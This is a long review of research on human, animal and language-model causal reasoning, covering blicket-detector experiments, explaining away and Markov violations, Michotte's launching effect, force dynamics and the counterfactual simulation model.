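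In some cases, people need to consider how common blickets are as well as which objects were on the machine when it lit up. Suppose that any blicket sets off the machine and that a third of all objects are blickets. A and B together light it up, which raises the probability that B is a blicket from 1/3 to 3/5. Then A lights it up alone. A is enough to explain the first result, so the probability for B falls back to 1/3. If five sixths of objects were blickets, the same two results would leave B at 5/6. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, in *Bayes and blickets*, studied how this prior knowledge affects children and adults. Ambuehl and colleagues report that changing how common blickets are changes the judgements people make from the same evidence.

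Children seem to learn causes from actions before they can learn them from events that nobody brought about. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe experiments in which two-year-olds saw a toy car hit a block, after which a light came on. If a person had pushed the car, the children would push it into the block to get the light. If the car had moved on its own, they learned to expect the light and looked towards it when the car hit the block, but they did not try to produce it. Children of about four can infer what to do from such correlations alone.

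Goddu and Gopnik describe this as a progression from "I cause" to "they cause" to "it causes". Many animals reach the first stage, as when a dog learns that barking gets someone to open the door. But even chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows have difficulty learning causal relations except from their own actions.

Children also do better than adults on one kind of blicket problem. The machine can follow an "either suffices" rule, where any one blicket sets it off, or a "both needed" rule, where it takes two blickets together. Lucas and others first showed people evidence for one of the rules and then gave them ambiguous evidence about new objects. Suppose the machine does nothing for D alone but lights up for D and F together. Under the first rule, F is a blicket and D is not. Under the second, both are blickets.

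After seeing evidence for a "both needed" rule, four-year-olds tended to say that D was a blicket, while adults mostly stuck with "either suffices". Guessing would not explain the children's success, because they did equally well with both rules.

The usual explanation is that children are less committed to a view of how causes work, while adults have learned that a single cause is often enough and need more evidence to give up that assumption. Children's exploration also seems less affected by the rule. *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that children who could try out objects on an online blicket machine performed about 12.4 actions under either rule.

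### Adults who choose their own tests

The adults in those studies only watched. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether they would do better if they could experiment. The researchers recruited 306 adults and gave them a machine with four objects, some of which were "nexioms", a new word chosen so that nobody would recognise the blicket task. There were three groups of 102:

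- Active explorers tested any objects they liked and stopped when they were ready.
- Observers each watched the tests and results of one active explorer.
- Proposers planned their own tests but saw the results of an active explorer's tests instead.

Half of each group had a "both needed" rule. At the end, participants said which objects were nexioms and chose between the two rules. These are the results for "both needed":

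| Group | Exactly the right objects | Right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Observers | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Proposers | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Active explorers also did best under "either suffices", though all the groups found that rule easier.

The observers saw the same results as the explorers, so the gap between them is good evidence that choosing the tests helps. An explorer knows what question each test was meant to answer, while an observer has to guess. Samiei and colleagues conclude from the proposers' results that planning tests is not enough and that people have to see what their own tests produce. But the proposers did far worse than people who planned nothing. Perhaps they were confused by seeing results from tests other than the ones they had in mind, in which case their low scores are weak evidence about the value of planning.

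Even active explorers found the "both needed" rule harder, running 9.6 tests on average against 6.4 for "either suffices". Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the greater ambiguity of the evidence, but the ambiguity depends on how people test. With four objects there are 15 possible sets of nexioms and two rules, which makes 30 hypotheses if at least one object is a nexiom. After someone tests one object alone, 9 hypotheses remain if the machine lights up and 21 if it stays dark. When two nexioms are both needed, testing one object at a time always leaves the machine dark.

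Now suppose the person puts all four objects on the machine and takes one away. The numbers are reversed, with 21 hypotheses surviving if the machine stays lit and 9 if it goes dark. Under "both needed", taking away either nexiom makes it go dark. Someone who removed objects one at a time would therefore find this rule as easily as someone who tried objects one at a time would find "either suffices". Adults in the experiment typically began with single objects and only gradually moved to pairs.

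### Language agents at the same machine

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several steps and sees the results. Early language models did badly on blicket problems even when they only had to interpret evidence. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA largely failed to track the evidence in such tasks, and suggested that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world and cannot come from language alone.

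GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did consistently worse when both blickets were needed than when one was enough. The difference did not come from the rule itself, since a program that always chose the most informative test solved every game and took about as many actions under either rule.

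Poor exploration was part of the problem, and some models narrowed down the hypotheses more slowly than a program that acted at random. But when GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models the results from the program that chose informative actions, only DeepSeek-R1 scored near-perfectly. On a version of the task by Lucas and others, most models also favoured the "either suffices" rule after seeing evidence against it, as adults do but four-year-olds do not. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from text written mostly by adults.

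The researchers removed the model's difficulty with "both needed" rules without retraining it. They had the model write down many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the model did as well on "both needed" rules as on "either suffices" rules. This suggests that the models could reason about "both needed" rules but seldom considered them unprompted.

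Samiei and colleagues also gave their task to six models, with 24 trials for each rule. A trial counted as solved only if the model got both the objects and the rule right.

| | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
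| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models remained below the top human performers, but they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 solved 92% of the "both needed" trials, against 67% for the people who explored actively. In the trials they solved, GPT-5 averaged about 10 tests and the people about 11. Unlike GPT-5, the other five models showed a large gap between the two rules.

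In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every standard problem right under both rules. The instructions named the two possible rules, which may have helped, since earlier models seldom arrived at "both needed" without being told. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that a system trained mainly on language cannot learn this way.

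The model made mistakes when the machine broke the usual assumptions. When the right pair worked only 70% of the time, the model solved 77% of the problems. When the objects also had to go on in a particular order, it solved 20%. In another version, the rule changed partway through, without notice, from one pair of objects to a set of three. The model found the new rule in 73% of the runs in which it kept testing after the change. Written instructions to try objects singly, then in combination, and then review the evidence raised this to 94%.

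Models may also choose tests that are unlikely to disprove their current guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models guess a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing new sets. The models mostly proposed sets that fitted their guess. Some of the models also played a blicket game, and those that more often chose tests that should fail if their guess was right were more successful. Prompting models to try something opposite to their last test helped those that reason at length before answering. Qwen3-32B, for example, improved from 57% to 86%.

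The measure should be interpreted carefully, because a test that fits a guess can still refute it. Someone who guesses that either A or B is enough to light up the machine expects A alone to do so. If the machine stays dark, the guess is wrong, yet Jhaveri and colleagues would count the test as confirming. Their measure may therefore partly reflect which rule a model had in mind, and not only how readily it tried to disprove its guess.

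### Learning causes by gaining control

Gopnik, Yiu's co-author, has proposed that people run such tests even when there is no reward for the answer because they are motivated by gains in what computer scientists call empowerment. An agent's empowerment is the greatest mutual information it can achieve between its actions and their outcomes, meaning how much one learns about the outcome by knowing which action the agent chose. It is high when the agent can bring about many different outcomes and reliably get the one it chooses.

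Yiu and colleagues illustrate empowerment with lights. A dial that reliably sets any of eight brightness levels gives 3 bits of control, because 2³ = 8, while an ordinary switch gives 1 bit. A dial that picks a brightness at random gives none, however varied the results. Empowerment therefore differs from a general appetite for new information, which could leave a learner fascinated by television static.

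Empowerment might also make structure learning easier. A child who looks for actions, her own or other people's, that reliably change something can find causal links one at a time, without comparing thousands of graphs. Infants seem to enjoy control for its own sake. When Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, three-month-olds kicked to make it move. In similar studies, infants smiled when their actions reliably had an effect but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. A more recent study found that infants alternated between kicking and keeping still. This would move the mobile less than constant kicking, but it would help them find out what kicking does.

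Yiu and colleagues tested the idea with 80 children aged five to ten, 120 adults and three imaginary machines that made stars. The first always made the same size, the second made a size that matched the slot used, and the third made sizes at random. When asked for a star smaller than any they had seen, 81% of adults and 46% of children chose the right slot on the second machine, compared with a third expected by chance. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the second.

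These answers show that people recognise a controllable machine and know how to use it. They are weaker evidence that people value control for its own sake, because anyone asked to make particular things would want that machine. The question about which machine to keep for play comes closer to testing this. Most adults (59%) again chose the second machine, but the children split about evenly among all three.

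The theoretical claim also goes further than the evidence. Yiu and colleagues argue that an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. But learning that the moon causes the tides gives nobody control over the tides. They reply that it lets us predict what would happen if someone could move the moon. That is true, but empowerment measures what an agent can actually do.

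People can also control an outcome without an accurate model of what causes it. A doctor whose drug helps patients only because they expect it to work does influence their recovery, and she could do so for years while crediting the drug itself.

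## Reasoning from a known causal structure

People often already know what causes what and have to work out what follows. A mechanic looking at a car that won't start knows the usual causes, but she has to judge how likely each one is and how much finding a flat battery should lower her suspicion of the starter motor. Psychologists study this kind of reasoning by describing a small causal graph to people, usually as a story, and asking how likely one variable is given the state of the others.

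### What a graph implies

The Markov condition lets us answer some questions without knowing how strong the arrows are. In the lamp chain, it meant that A didn't help predict C once B was known. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of jogging, which improves fitness and makes people lose weight. If these are the only arrows, then among people who jog, weight loss doesn't help predict fitness. In a common-effect graph, the condition makes the two causes independent as long as the effect is unknown.

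Take the panel of lamps again, with the graph A → B ← C. Lamps A and C are each on half the time, and each turns B on with probability 0.8. Suppose that B also comes on by itself 10% of the time. By the noisy-OR rule, B comes on with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 if only one of the other lamps is on, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 if both are. In 1,000 observations, we would expect:

| A | C | Times seen | Times B is on |
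|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 250 | 241 |
| on | off | 250 | 205 |
| off | on | 250 | 205 |
| off | off | 250 | 25 |

B is on 676 times, and A is on in 446 of those cases, or 66%. If the observer also sees that C is off, the probability that A is on rises to 205/230, or 89%. If she sees that C is on, it falls to 241/446, or 54%, hardly more than she would have guessed without looking at B. Psychologists call it explaining away when people lower their belief in one cause of an observed effect after learning that another cause was present.

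Explaining away depends on how the causes combine. Suppose instead that B comes on 82% of the time when A and C are both on, and 10% of the time otherwise. If B is on, A is on with probability 0.82, and learning that C is on raises this to 0.89.

The same reasoning applies to any group selected by an effect that has more than one cause. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a university that admits students either for their ability or because their parents donate money. Even if ability and wealth are unrelated in the population, admitted students with rich parents will tend to be less able than the others, because many of them got in through donations.

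### Where people follow the graph

People's judgements usually move in the direction the graph implies, though less far than they should. In an experiment by Morris and Larrick, people read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. They knew there was a 50% chance that the writer had chosen a side freely and a 50% chance that the writer had been assigned one, with each side equally likely. If half of all writers favour Castro, the probability that this writer does should rise from 50% to 75% after reading the essay, then fall back to 50% when readers learn that the side was assigned. The readers' belief did fall significantly when they learned this.

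People can also recognise when a variable has become irrelevant. Sussman and Oppenheimer had people predict one variable from two others in a system with no randomness. When the two were independent causes of the variable being predicted, people weighted them roughly equally. In chains and common-cause graphs, where one of the two was redundant given the other, they put nearly all the weight on the other.

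People also distinguish between seeing an action and performing it. Suppose that people who drink herbal tea at night sleep better. Perhaps the tea relaxes them and relaxation helps them sleep, which is a chain. Or perhaps relaxed people both drink more tea and sleep better, which makes relaxation a common cause. These two graphs are Markov equivalent, so seeing someone drink tea is equally good evidence that she is relaxed under either. But if she drinks it because a researcher told her to, her drinking it is evidence that she is relaxed only under the chain.

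Ambuehl and colleagues report that Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) tested this contrast. When participants learned only that an action had occurred, they drew the same conclusion about the middle variable under both graphs. When they learned that someone had chosen the action or been forced into it, they thought the middle variable was more likely under the chain.

### The dispute over rats

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, argued that rats draw the same distinction. Their rats learned by observation that a light went with a tone and also with food, which fits a graph with the light as a common cause. When these rats later heard the tone, they expected food, as if they had inferred that the light had been on. In the final test, the chamber contained a lever. Some rats produced the tone by touching it, while others heard the same pattern of tones whatever they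 did. The rats that produced the tone checked the food trough less often than the others.

On the causal account, these rats attributed the tone to the lever, so they no longer treated it as evidence of the light or of food. Simple association theories predict no difference, because the rats had learned the same link between tone and food regardless of who produced the tone.

*Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* points out that the causal account assumes rats treat an earlier event as the cause of a later one and combine separately learned pairs of events into a single graph. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that Blaisdell and colleagues called the lever press an intervention but treated it no differently from any other possible cause.

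The objection matters because explaining away and intervening give the same answer in this case. If lamp C always turned B on, seeing C on would return the probability of A to exactly 50%, just as forcing B on would. Likewise, a rat could stop expecting food by explaining the tone away, without any idea that its own actions are special. A simpler possibility is that the rat is always at the lever, rather than at the food trough, when the lever produces the tone.

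If the causal account is right, the rats learned causal relations by watching, which seems to conflict with evidence that even chimpanzees have difficulty learning them except from their own actions. But the rats only had to work out that food was not coming, whereas the chimpanzees had to find out how to make something happen.

### Where people depart from it

In 2014 Rehder asked people to assume that three variables formed a chain. Even when he told them the state of the middle variable, they judged the last one more likely if the first was present. When two effects shared a cause, they used one effect to predict the other even though they knew the state of the cause. When two causes shared an effect, they treated the causes as correlated for no apparent reason. Psychologists call such judgements Markov violations. Rehder found them with abstract variables as well as familiar subjects.

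People often explain away too little, and sometimes not at all. They seem to do it less when they read a description of the probabilities than when they learn them from a series of cases. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* (Rottman and Hastie, 2015) examines the effect of experience. Ambuehl and colleagues call the evidence on Markov violations mixed.

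People are also more confident when they reason from cause to effect than from effect to cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it is more likely that a blue-eyed mother has a blue-eyed daughter or that a blue-eyed girl has a blue-eyed mother. Most people chose the first. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities must be equal, because each is the number of mother-daughter pairs in which both have blue eyes, divided by the same total. One explanation is that people consider other causes, such as the father's eyes, when they reason back from the daughter, but forget them when they reason forward from the mother.

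### Why people link variables that should be independent

One explanation for Markov violations and weak explaining away is that people assume there are causes that nobody mentioned. This easily accounts for weak explaining away. If lamp B came on by itself 40% of the time instead of 10%, learning that C was on rather than off would lower the probability of A from 69% to 53%, a fall of 16 points instead of 35.

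However, extra causes that act only on B leave A and C independent, so they can't explain why people treat the two causes as correlated. An unmentioned factor could explain this only if it affected both variables. In the jogging example, that factor might be cycling, which also improves fitness and makes people lose weight.

Another explanation is an associative bias, in which people expect causally linked variables to occur together. The presence of one variable then makes the others seem more likely, even where the causal graph rules this out.

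A third possibility is that people reason by imagining a biased sample of the system's possible states. In Davis and Rehder's model of this kind, the mutation sampler, the reasoner starts from a state in which everything is present or everything is absent, changes one variable at a time, and judges from the states she passes through. With unlimited steps she would get the right answer, but after only a few her judgement still depends too much on the starting state. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues found that the model fitted a group of students best when it took about four steps.

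Suppose a fifth of the lamp states someone imagines are starting states, half with every lamp on and half with every lamp off, while the rest occur as often as they should. She will think A is on 60% of the time when C is on and 40% of the time when C is off, though the two lamps are independent. She will also explain away too weakly, lowering her belief in A by 25 points instead of 35. Biased sampling therefore produces both errors, so it may explain how an associative bias could arise and need not be a rival explanation.

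Several kinds of experiment could separate these explanations:

- **Changing the story but not the graph.** If people add unmentioned causes, violations should depend on whether the story suggests a shared one. Park and Sloman gave people examples such as living in Africa, which leads people to wear both sunglasses and long sleeves. In one version, strong sunlight explained both habits. In the other, the sleeves were protection against malaria. Averaged over several such examples, learning that one effect was absent lowered the rating of the other from 75.8 to 66.5 when the two shared a mechanism, and only from 75.1 to 72.0 when they didn't.
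- **Removing the story.** Abstract variables give people little reason to suppose any particular hidden cause. Rehder's finding that violations persist with such variables therefore suggests that hidden causes are not the whole explanation.
- **Limiting the time.** If people judge from a few imagined states, hurrying them should leave them with fewer and make their errors worse. Time pressure does not appear to drive the errors, which is awkward for the sampling account unless people stop after a few states however long they have.
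- **Using causes that prevent.** Suppose that A turns B on and C turns it off. If people simply expect everything in a graph to occur together, A should still seem more likely when C is on. A sampler that starts from states that fit the arrows would begin with A and B on and C off, or the reverse, so A should seem less likely when C is on. Rehder (2024), in *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, fitted the mutation sampler and the standard model to people's judgements about graphs with preventive links.

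Ambuehl and colleagues know of no explanation that is widely thought to fit all the results.

### When a Markov violation is a mistake

A judgement can violate the Markov condition only relative to a particular graph, and Park and Sloman's participants may have been reasoning correctly from a richer one. Suppose that the sun is strong on 80% of days in the place they have in mind. On those days someone there has an 80% chance of wearing sunglasses and, independently, an 80% chance of wearing long sleeves, and on other days each chance is 50%. Learning that the person is not wearing long sleeves is then evidence against strong sun, which a reasoner using the simpler graph would ignore. It lowers the probability of strong sun from 80% to 62% and the probability of sunglasses from 74% to 68%.

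This defence doesn't cover cases where experimenters explicitly tell participants to assume that the world works as described. Participants who then bring in outside causes have failed to follow an instruction. But bringing in outside causes would usually be sensible in ordinary life, because nobody gives us a complete causal graph.

A more serious difficulty is that some hidden factor can be found to justify almost any answer. The defence is convincing only if there is separate evidence that the reasoner had the richer graph in mind, or if the same graph also fits her other answers. Park and Sloman supplied such evidence by changing the mechanism, and it accounted for about two thirds of the fall in the ratings. No richer graph could justify the answers about blue-eyed mothers, because the equality in that case follows from the frequencies alone, whatever causes eye colour.

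### Language models and students on the same questions

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked more than 20 language models questions about a common-effect graph and compared their answers with those of 48 New York University students in an earlier experiment by Rehder and Waldmann. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. In a typical question, mobility and urbanisation are both high, and the task is to rate how likely low interest in religion is from 0 to 100. There were 11 such questions, each with a different combination of known and unknown variables.

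The stories didn't include the strength or frequency of the causes, so the answers had no correct numerical values. Dettki and colleagues instead looked at the pattern of answers. Like the students, the models judged the effect more likely when more of its causes were present. But most models, unlike the students, treated the causes as independent and, when the effect was present, judged one cause much less likely after learning that another was present (explaining away).

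The models also relied more heavily on the stated causes. Dettki and colleagues fitted a noisy-OR model to each set of answers and subtracted the background rate from the average strength of the two causes. The result is 1 for a reasoner who thinks each cause always produces the effect and nothing else does. The students scored about 0.45 (Dettki, 2025, *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1.

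The strong explaining away probably follows from this reliance on the stated causes. If each of two causes always produces the effect and nothing else does, then seeing the effect with one cause absent makes the other certain. With one cause present, the probability of the other returns to its base rate, say 50%. A reasoner who ignores unmentioned causes should therefore explain away by as much as 50 points.

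### How large the human effect is

The students' explaining away looks weaker on one measure than on another. Dettki's written definition in *Reasoning Strategies* compares belief in one cause when the other is unknown with belief when the other is present, but her chart plots belief when the other cause is absent minus belief when it is present. For the lamps, the difference is 12 points on the first measure and 35 on the second.

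The human figure of about 0.1, or 10 points, is on the second measure. *Reasoning Strategies* reports 0.099, and the 2026 study reports about 0.1 and gives the formula as absent minus present. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) uses the same comparison and reports 0.09. The students' 10 points should therefore be compared with the lamps' 35 points, because comparing them with the lamps' 12 would make the students look almost perfect.

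The lamps are only an example, and the students may have assumed weaker causes. Dettki, Lake and colleagues estimated the priors and strengths that best fitted the students' answers in the same experiment. With the average values, belief in one cause should fall from about 78% when the other is absent to 60% when it is present. The students' ratings fell by less than these 18 points, so they seem to have explained away too little even by their own assumptions. The calculation is rough, because an average of many students' assumptions may not describe any one of them. Also, the models wrote a number, but the students moved a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their ratings near the middle and shrunk every difference.

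### What changed between the studies

The 2025 study by Dettki, Lake and colleagues covered only four models, and its results were much more mixed. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead judged one cause more likely when the other was present, and they treated the causes as more correlated than the students did. The mutation sampler fitted every model except GPT-4o better than the standard model did.

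*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* found that 27 of 30 models explained away, 24 of them more strongly than the students. The paper counted the same GPT-5 model more than once if it ran with different amounts of reasoning, so there were fewer than 30 distinct systems.

Some of the improvement comes from letting models reason before they answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers had a correlation of about 0.34 with the students' answers when it had to reply with only a number, and about 0.85 when it reasoned step by step. Eight models treated the causes as dependent when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning helped most of these eight but made some other models worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

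The published experiment might have been in the models' training data, or the models might have relied on learned associations about cities and religion. Dettki, Wu and Rehder therefore replaced the variables' names with random strings in some prompts and added irrelevant sentences to others. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers throughout. Many other models explained away less when prompts contained irrelevant text, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored the effect. The researchers had no human answers to the altered prompts, so it is unclear whether the students would have coped as well.

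These results don't establish that most of the models are better causal reasoners than the students. The prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that people and models may have interpreted this differently. Ignoring them suits a puzzle, where the stated causes are the only ones, but a doctor who did the same would be certain of one disease as soon as she had ruled out the other on her list. It is harder to defend the students for treating the causes as correlated, since nothing in the story linked them.

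Language models share human biases on some graphs. Keshmirian and others, in a study that Dettki, Lake and colleagues summarise, asked people and language models how strongly C causes B when the link appears on its own, in a chain A → C → B, or in a common-cause graph A ← C → B. The strength of the link should not depend on whether C has a cause or another effect, yet people rated it highest in the chain. The models showed the same pattern when their temperature setting, which controls how random their output is, was high enough.

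## Seeing causes and simulating how things would have gone

Sometimes people seem to just see one thing make another happen, without working out the causal relation. In the 1940s the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte studied this with a simple display. A black square slides towards a stationary red square and stops on touching it, and the red square immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. People typically say that the black square bumped into the red one and made it go, which Michotte called the launching effect. If the black square keeps going after contact and the two travel together, people say that it pushes or carries the red one, which he called entraining.

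Michotte's squares were short stretches of line on a spinning paper disc, seen through a slit, so nothing in the display pushed anything. White (2025) points out in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* that the impression doesn't match the physics of real collisions either. Colliding objects exert equal forces on each other, so the red square stops the black one as much as the black one moves the red. But people report only that the black square moves the red one.

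### Delays and gaps

Michotte reported that the impression was fragile. If the red square waited 70 milliseconds before moving, his observers reported launching less often, and at about 150 milliseconds they no longer reported it. But there were only three observers, all experienced, and Michotte was one of them. White repeated the experiment with 50 students, who rated their agreement with three descriptions. These are some of the mean ratings out of 10:

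| Delay (milliseconds) | Black made red move by bumping into it | Same, but red seemed to "stick" briefly first | Red moved independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 33 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 67 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

The students noticed a delay of a thirtieth of a second, but even when the delay was a fifth of a second, few of them thought the red square had moved by itself. A short delay therefore weakens the impression and changes its character without destroying it. White cautions that at long delays the students may have reported what they thought must have happened rather than what they saw.

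Gaps had a larger effect. The mean launching rating fell from 6.3 when the black square stopped 3 millimetres short of the red one to 2.7 when it stopped 90 millimetres short. Faster squares raised the ratings a little. Michotte had claimed that at high speeds the impression could occur even with a gap of half a metre, more than five times the widest gap that White tested.

### Evidence that the impression is visual

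If launching is something people see, the perception of it should appear early in life and behave like other products of vision. Leslie and Keeble (1987) tested the first prediction with six-month-old infants. They showed a film of one object launching another until the infants lost interest, then played it backwards, and the infants began to look again. When the original film had a delay at the moment of contact, reversing it did not revive their interest.

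Reversing either film changes the direction of movement and the order in which the objects move, but only reversing the film without a delay also swaps the launching object and the launched one. Leslie and Keeble's result therefore suggests that the infants had noticed which object launched the other.

But looking time shows only that infants can tell two films apart. They may have seen the launch as one connected event and the delayed version as two separate movements, without any idea that one object made the other move. The result doesn't show that the ability is innate, because infants can learn a good deal in their first six months, and the three-month-olds with the mobile were already learning. White also cites a study by Bélanger and Desrochers in which infants of about six months did not distinguish entraining from versions with a gap or a delay, though adults did.

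Adaptation studies provide evidence from adults. After someone stares at a waterfall, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards, because the parts of the visual system that detect downward motion have become less responsive. Ohl and Rolfs (2025), in *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction*, looked for a similar aftereffect with launches. One disc moved towards another and stopped, overlapping it by a varying amount, and the second disc then moved off. With no overlap this looks like a launch, and with complete overlap it looks as if the first disc passed over the second.

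Before adaptation, observers were equally likely to report a launch or a pass when the discs overlapped by 60%. After they had watched 320 launches in the same direction, this 50/50 point fell to 40%, so they saw many displays as passes that they had previously seen as launches. Launches in the opposite direction moved it only to 55%, as did a control display in which the first disc slid across the second and stopped on the far side before the second moved. The aftereffect carried over to launches at a different speed, and mostly to discs with their colours swapped.

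Earlier studies had found that the aftereffect appears only at the place on the retina where the adapting launches fell. Someone who had merely become stricter about what to call a launch would apply the new standard everywhere, so this is good evidence of a visual process. It is less clear what that process detects. Ohl and Rolfs tested only eight observers in each experiment and asked them to choose between "launch" and "pass". An observer could answer by noticing whether two things collided, and a process that detects collisions need not represent one thing as causing another.

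### What people might be perceiving

Hume held that people infer causation and never perceive it. Michotte thought that they do perceive it, because they see the black square's motion continue in the red square. If he was right, the delay that spoils the impression of launching should be about as long as the pause that makes a single square's motion look broken. Michotte found such a match, but White did not. A pause of 17 milliseconds cut the students' ratings of continuous motion from 9.5 to 4.2, while a delay of 17 milliseconds left the launching rating at 8.9.

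Other psychologists have proposed a built-in detector that responds whenever one object touches another and the other immediately moves off. White's results count against this idea too. In one display, the red square was at the end of a row of squares that started moving one after another. In another, it was already moving to and fro before the black square arrived. Both displays contained a perfect launch, but the mean ratings were 2.9 and 3.8, compared with 8.6 for the launch alone. A defender could reply that the detector is also sensitive to the surroundings, but would then have to say which surroundings stop it from responding.

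Perhaps people instead learn what collisions look like by watching them and then match new displays to a stored pattern, or schema. This would explain why delays matter, since struck objects don't normally wait before moving. But the standard launch is unrealistic, because in real collisions the struck object usually moves more slowly than the striking one did, and the striking object doesn't stop dead. In four experiments with 752 people, Bechlivanidis, Schlottmann and Lagnado (2019, *Causal Impressions in Novel, Unrealistic Events*) also found causal impressions of sequences that psychologists had widely considered non-causal. They argue that people can form such impressions from a single event unlike any they have seen before.

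White describes one of the team's results, in which people rated a launch with a 250-millisecond delay above 60 out of 100 if they saw it first, but below 50 if they had already seen a standard launch. White suspects that the first ratings reflected judgement, since three short films should not change what people see. The question also asked whether one object "somehow" made the other move, which invites speculation. The objection is fair, but it applies to much of the research on launching, which relies on similar ratings.

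A fourth explanation, which White favours, is that people draw on their experience of moving things themselves. When someone pushes a cup, she sees it move and feels the force she exerts. If memory stores the two together, seeing a similar movement could bring back the feeling of force, even if the objects are squares on a screen. This would explain why people attribute more force to the black square than to the red one. It would also explain why people strongly reported pulling in several of White's displays, although lifeless objects rarely pull one another. White concedes, however, that the hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't specify which experiences people need.

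### Forces and the meaning of "cause"

The psychologist Phillip Wolff uses forces to explain what people mean by causal words. In his force dynamics theory, an "affector" acts on a "patient", and the right verb depends on the answers to three questions.

| Verb | Does the patient tend towards the result? | Does the affector push the same way as that tendency? | Does the result occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
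| cause | no | no | yes |
| enable | yes | yes | yes |
| prevent | yes | no | no |

If a motorboat is steering away from a buoy and the wind blows it into the buoy, the wind causes the boat to hit the buoy. If the boat is already heading for the buoy and a following wind helps it get there, the wind enables it to hit the buoy. If the boat is heading for the buoy and the wind pushes it off course, the wind prevents a collision. The launching display fits the pattern for "cause", because the black square overcomes the red square's tendency to stay at rest.

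*Cause and Burn* links Wolff's theory to the view, found in process theories of causation, that a cause produces its effect rather than merely making a difference to it. Such accounts have difficulty explaining how absences can be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, but a failure to act exerts no force. The patient's tendency also involves more than the actual forces, because saying where the boat was tending is close to saying what it would have done without the wind.

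### The counterfactual simulation model

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* that people judge causes by mentally simulating what would have happened if something in the scene had been different. Gerstenberg (2024) explains in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that this requires a mental model of how the world works, and the ability to change something in that model and simulate what follows.

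Imagine a clip in which ball B rolls towards a wall with a gate in it, on course to miss the gate. Ball A strikes B, and B goes through. To judge whether A caused this, the model does the following:

1. It records the outcome, which is that B went through the gate.
2. It removes A and leaves everything else as it was.
3. It lets B roll on, but shifts B's direction slightly at random at each moment after the point at which A would have struck it. This noise stands for people's uncertainty about where B would have gone.
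4. It repeats the simulation many times and counts how often the outcome differs from what happened.

If B misses the gate in 900 of 1,000 simulations, the score is 0.9. If B had been heading for the gatepost, the noise would send it through more often, and the score might be 0.6. Gerstenberg and his co-authors call this whether-causation, because it measures whether the outcome depended on A.

How-causation measures whether A affected how the outcome came about. The model shifts A's starting position by a tiny amount and checks whether B's path changes at all, so the answer is yes or no. In these clips, that amounts to whether A touched B, directly or through a chain of other balls.

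Ball A can be a how-cause but hardly a whether-cause, for example if it gives B a slight knock when B was already heading for the middle of the gate. It can also be a whether-cause without being a how-cause, if it never touches B but knocks aside a third ball that would have blocked B. The 2021 model also includes whether a cause would have been sufficient on its own.

Gerstenberg and colleagues tested the model with pairs of clips in which the same thing happened but something different would have happened without A. One could make such a pair by placing a block in B's original path in only one of the clips. People's judgements differed greatly between the two clips in a pair, and the model fitted them better than one based only on features of what actually happened. This is strong evidence against any account that considers only the contacts and movements in the clip. *Expectations affect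 physical causation judgments* (Gerstenberg and Icard, 2020) found that people's expectations about how objects normally behave also affect their causal judgements about physical animations.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* cites a 2017 eye-tracking experiment as further evidence of simulation. People who had to judge whether A caused B to go through or miss the gate looked at the balls and along the path B would have taken without A. People who only had to judge where B ended up looked along that path much less. The result makes it hard to dismiss simulation as something people invent afterwards to explain their answers. However, someone who looks ahead before the balls meet may only be predicting where B will go. This counts as counterfactual reasoning only if they use that prediction in their judgement after the collision has proved it wrong.

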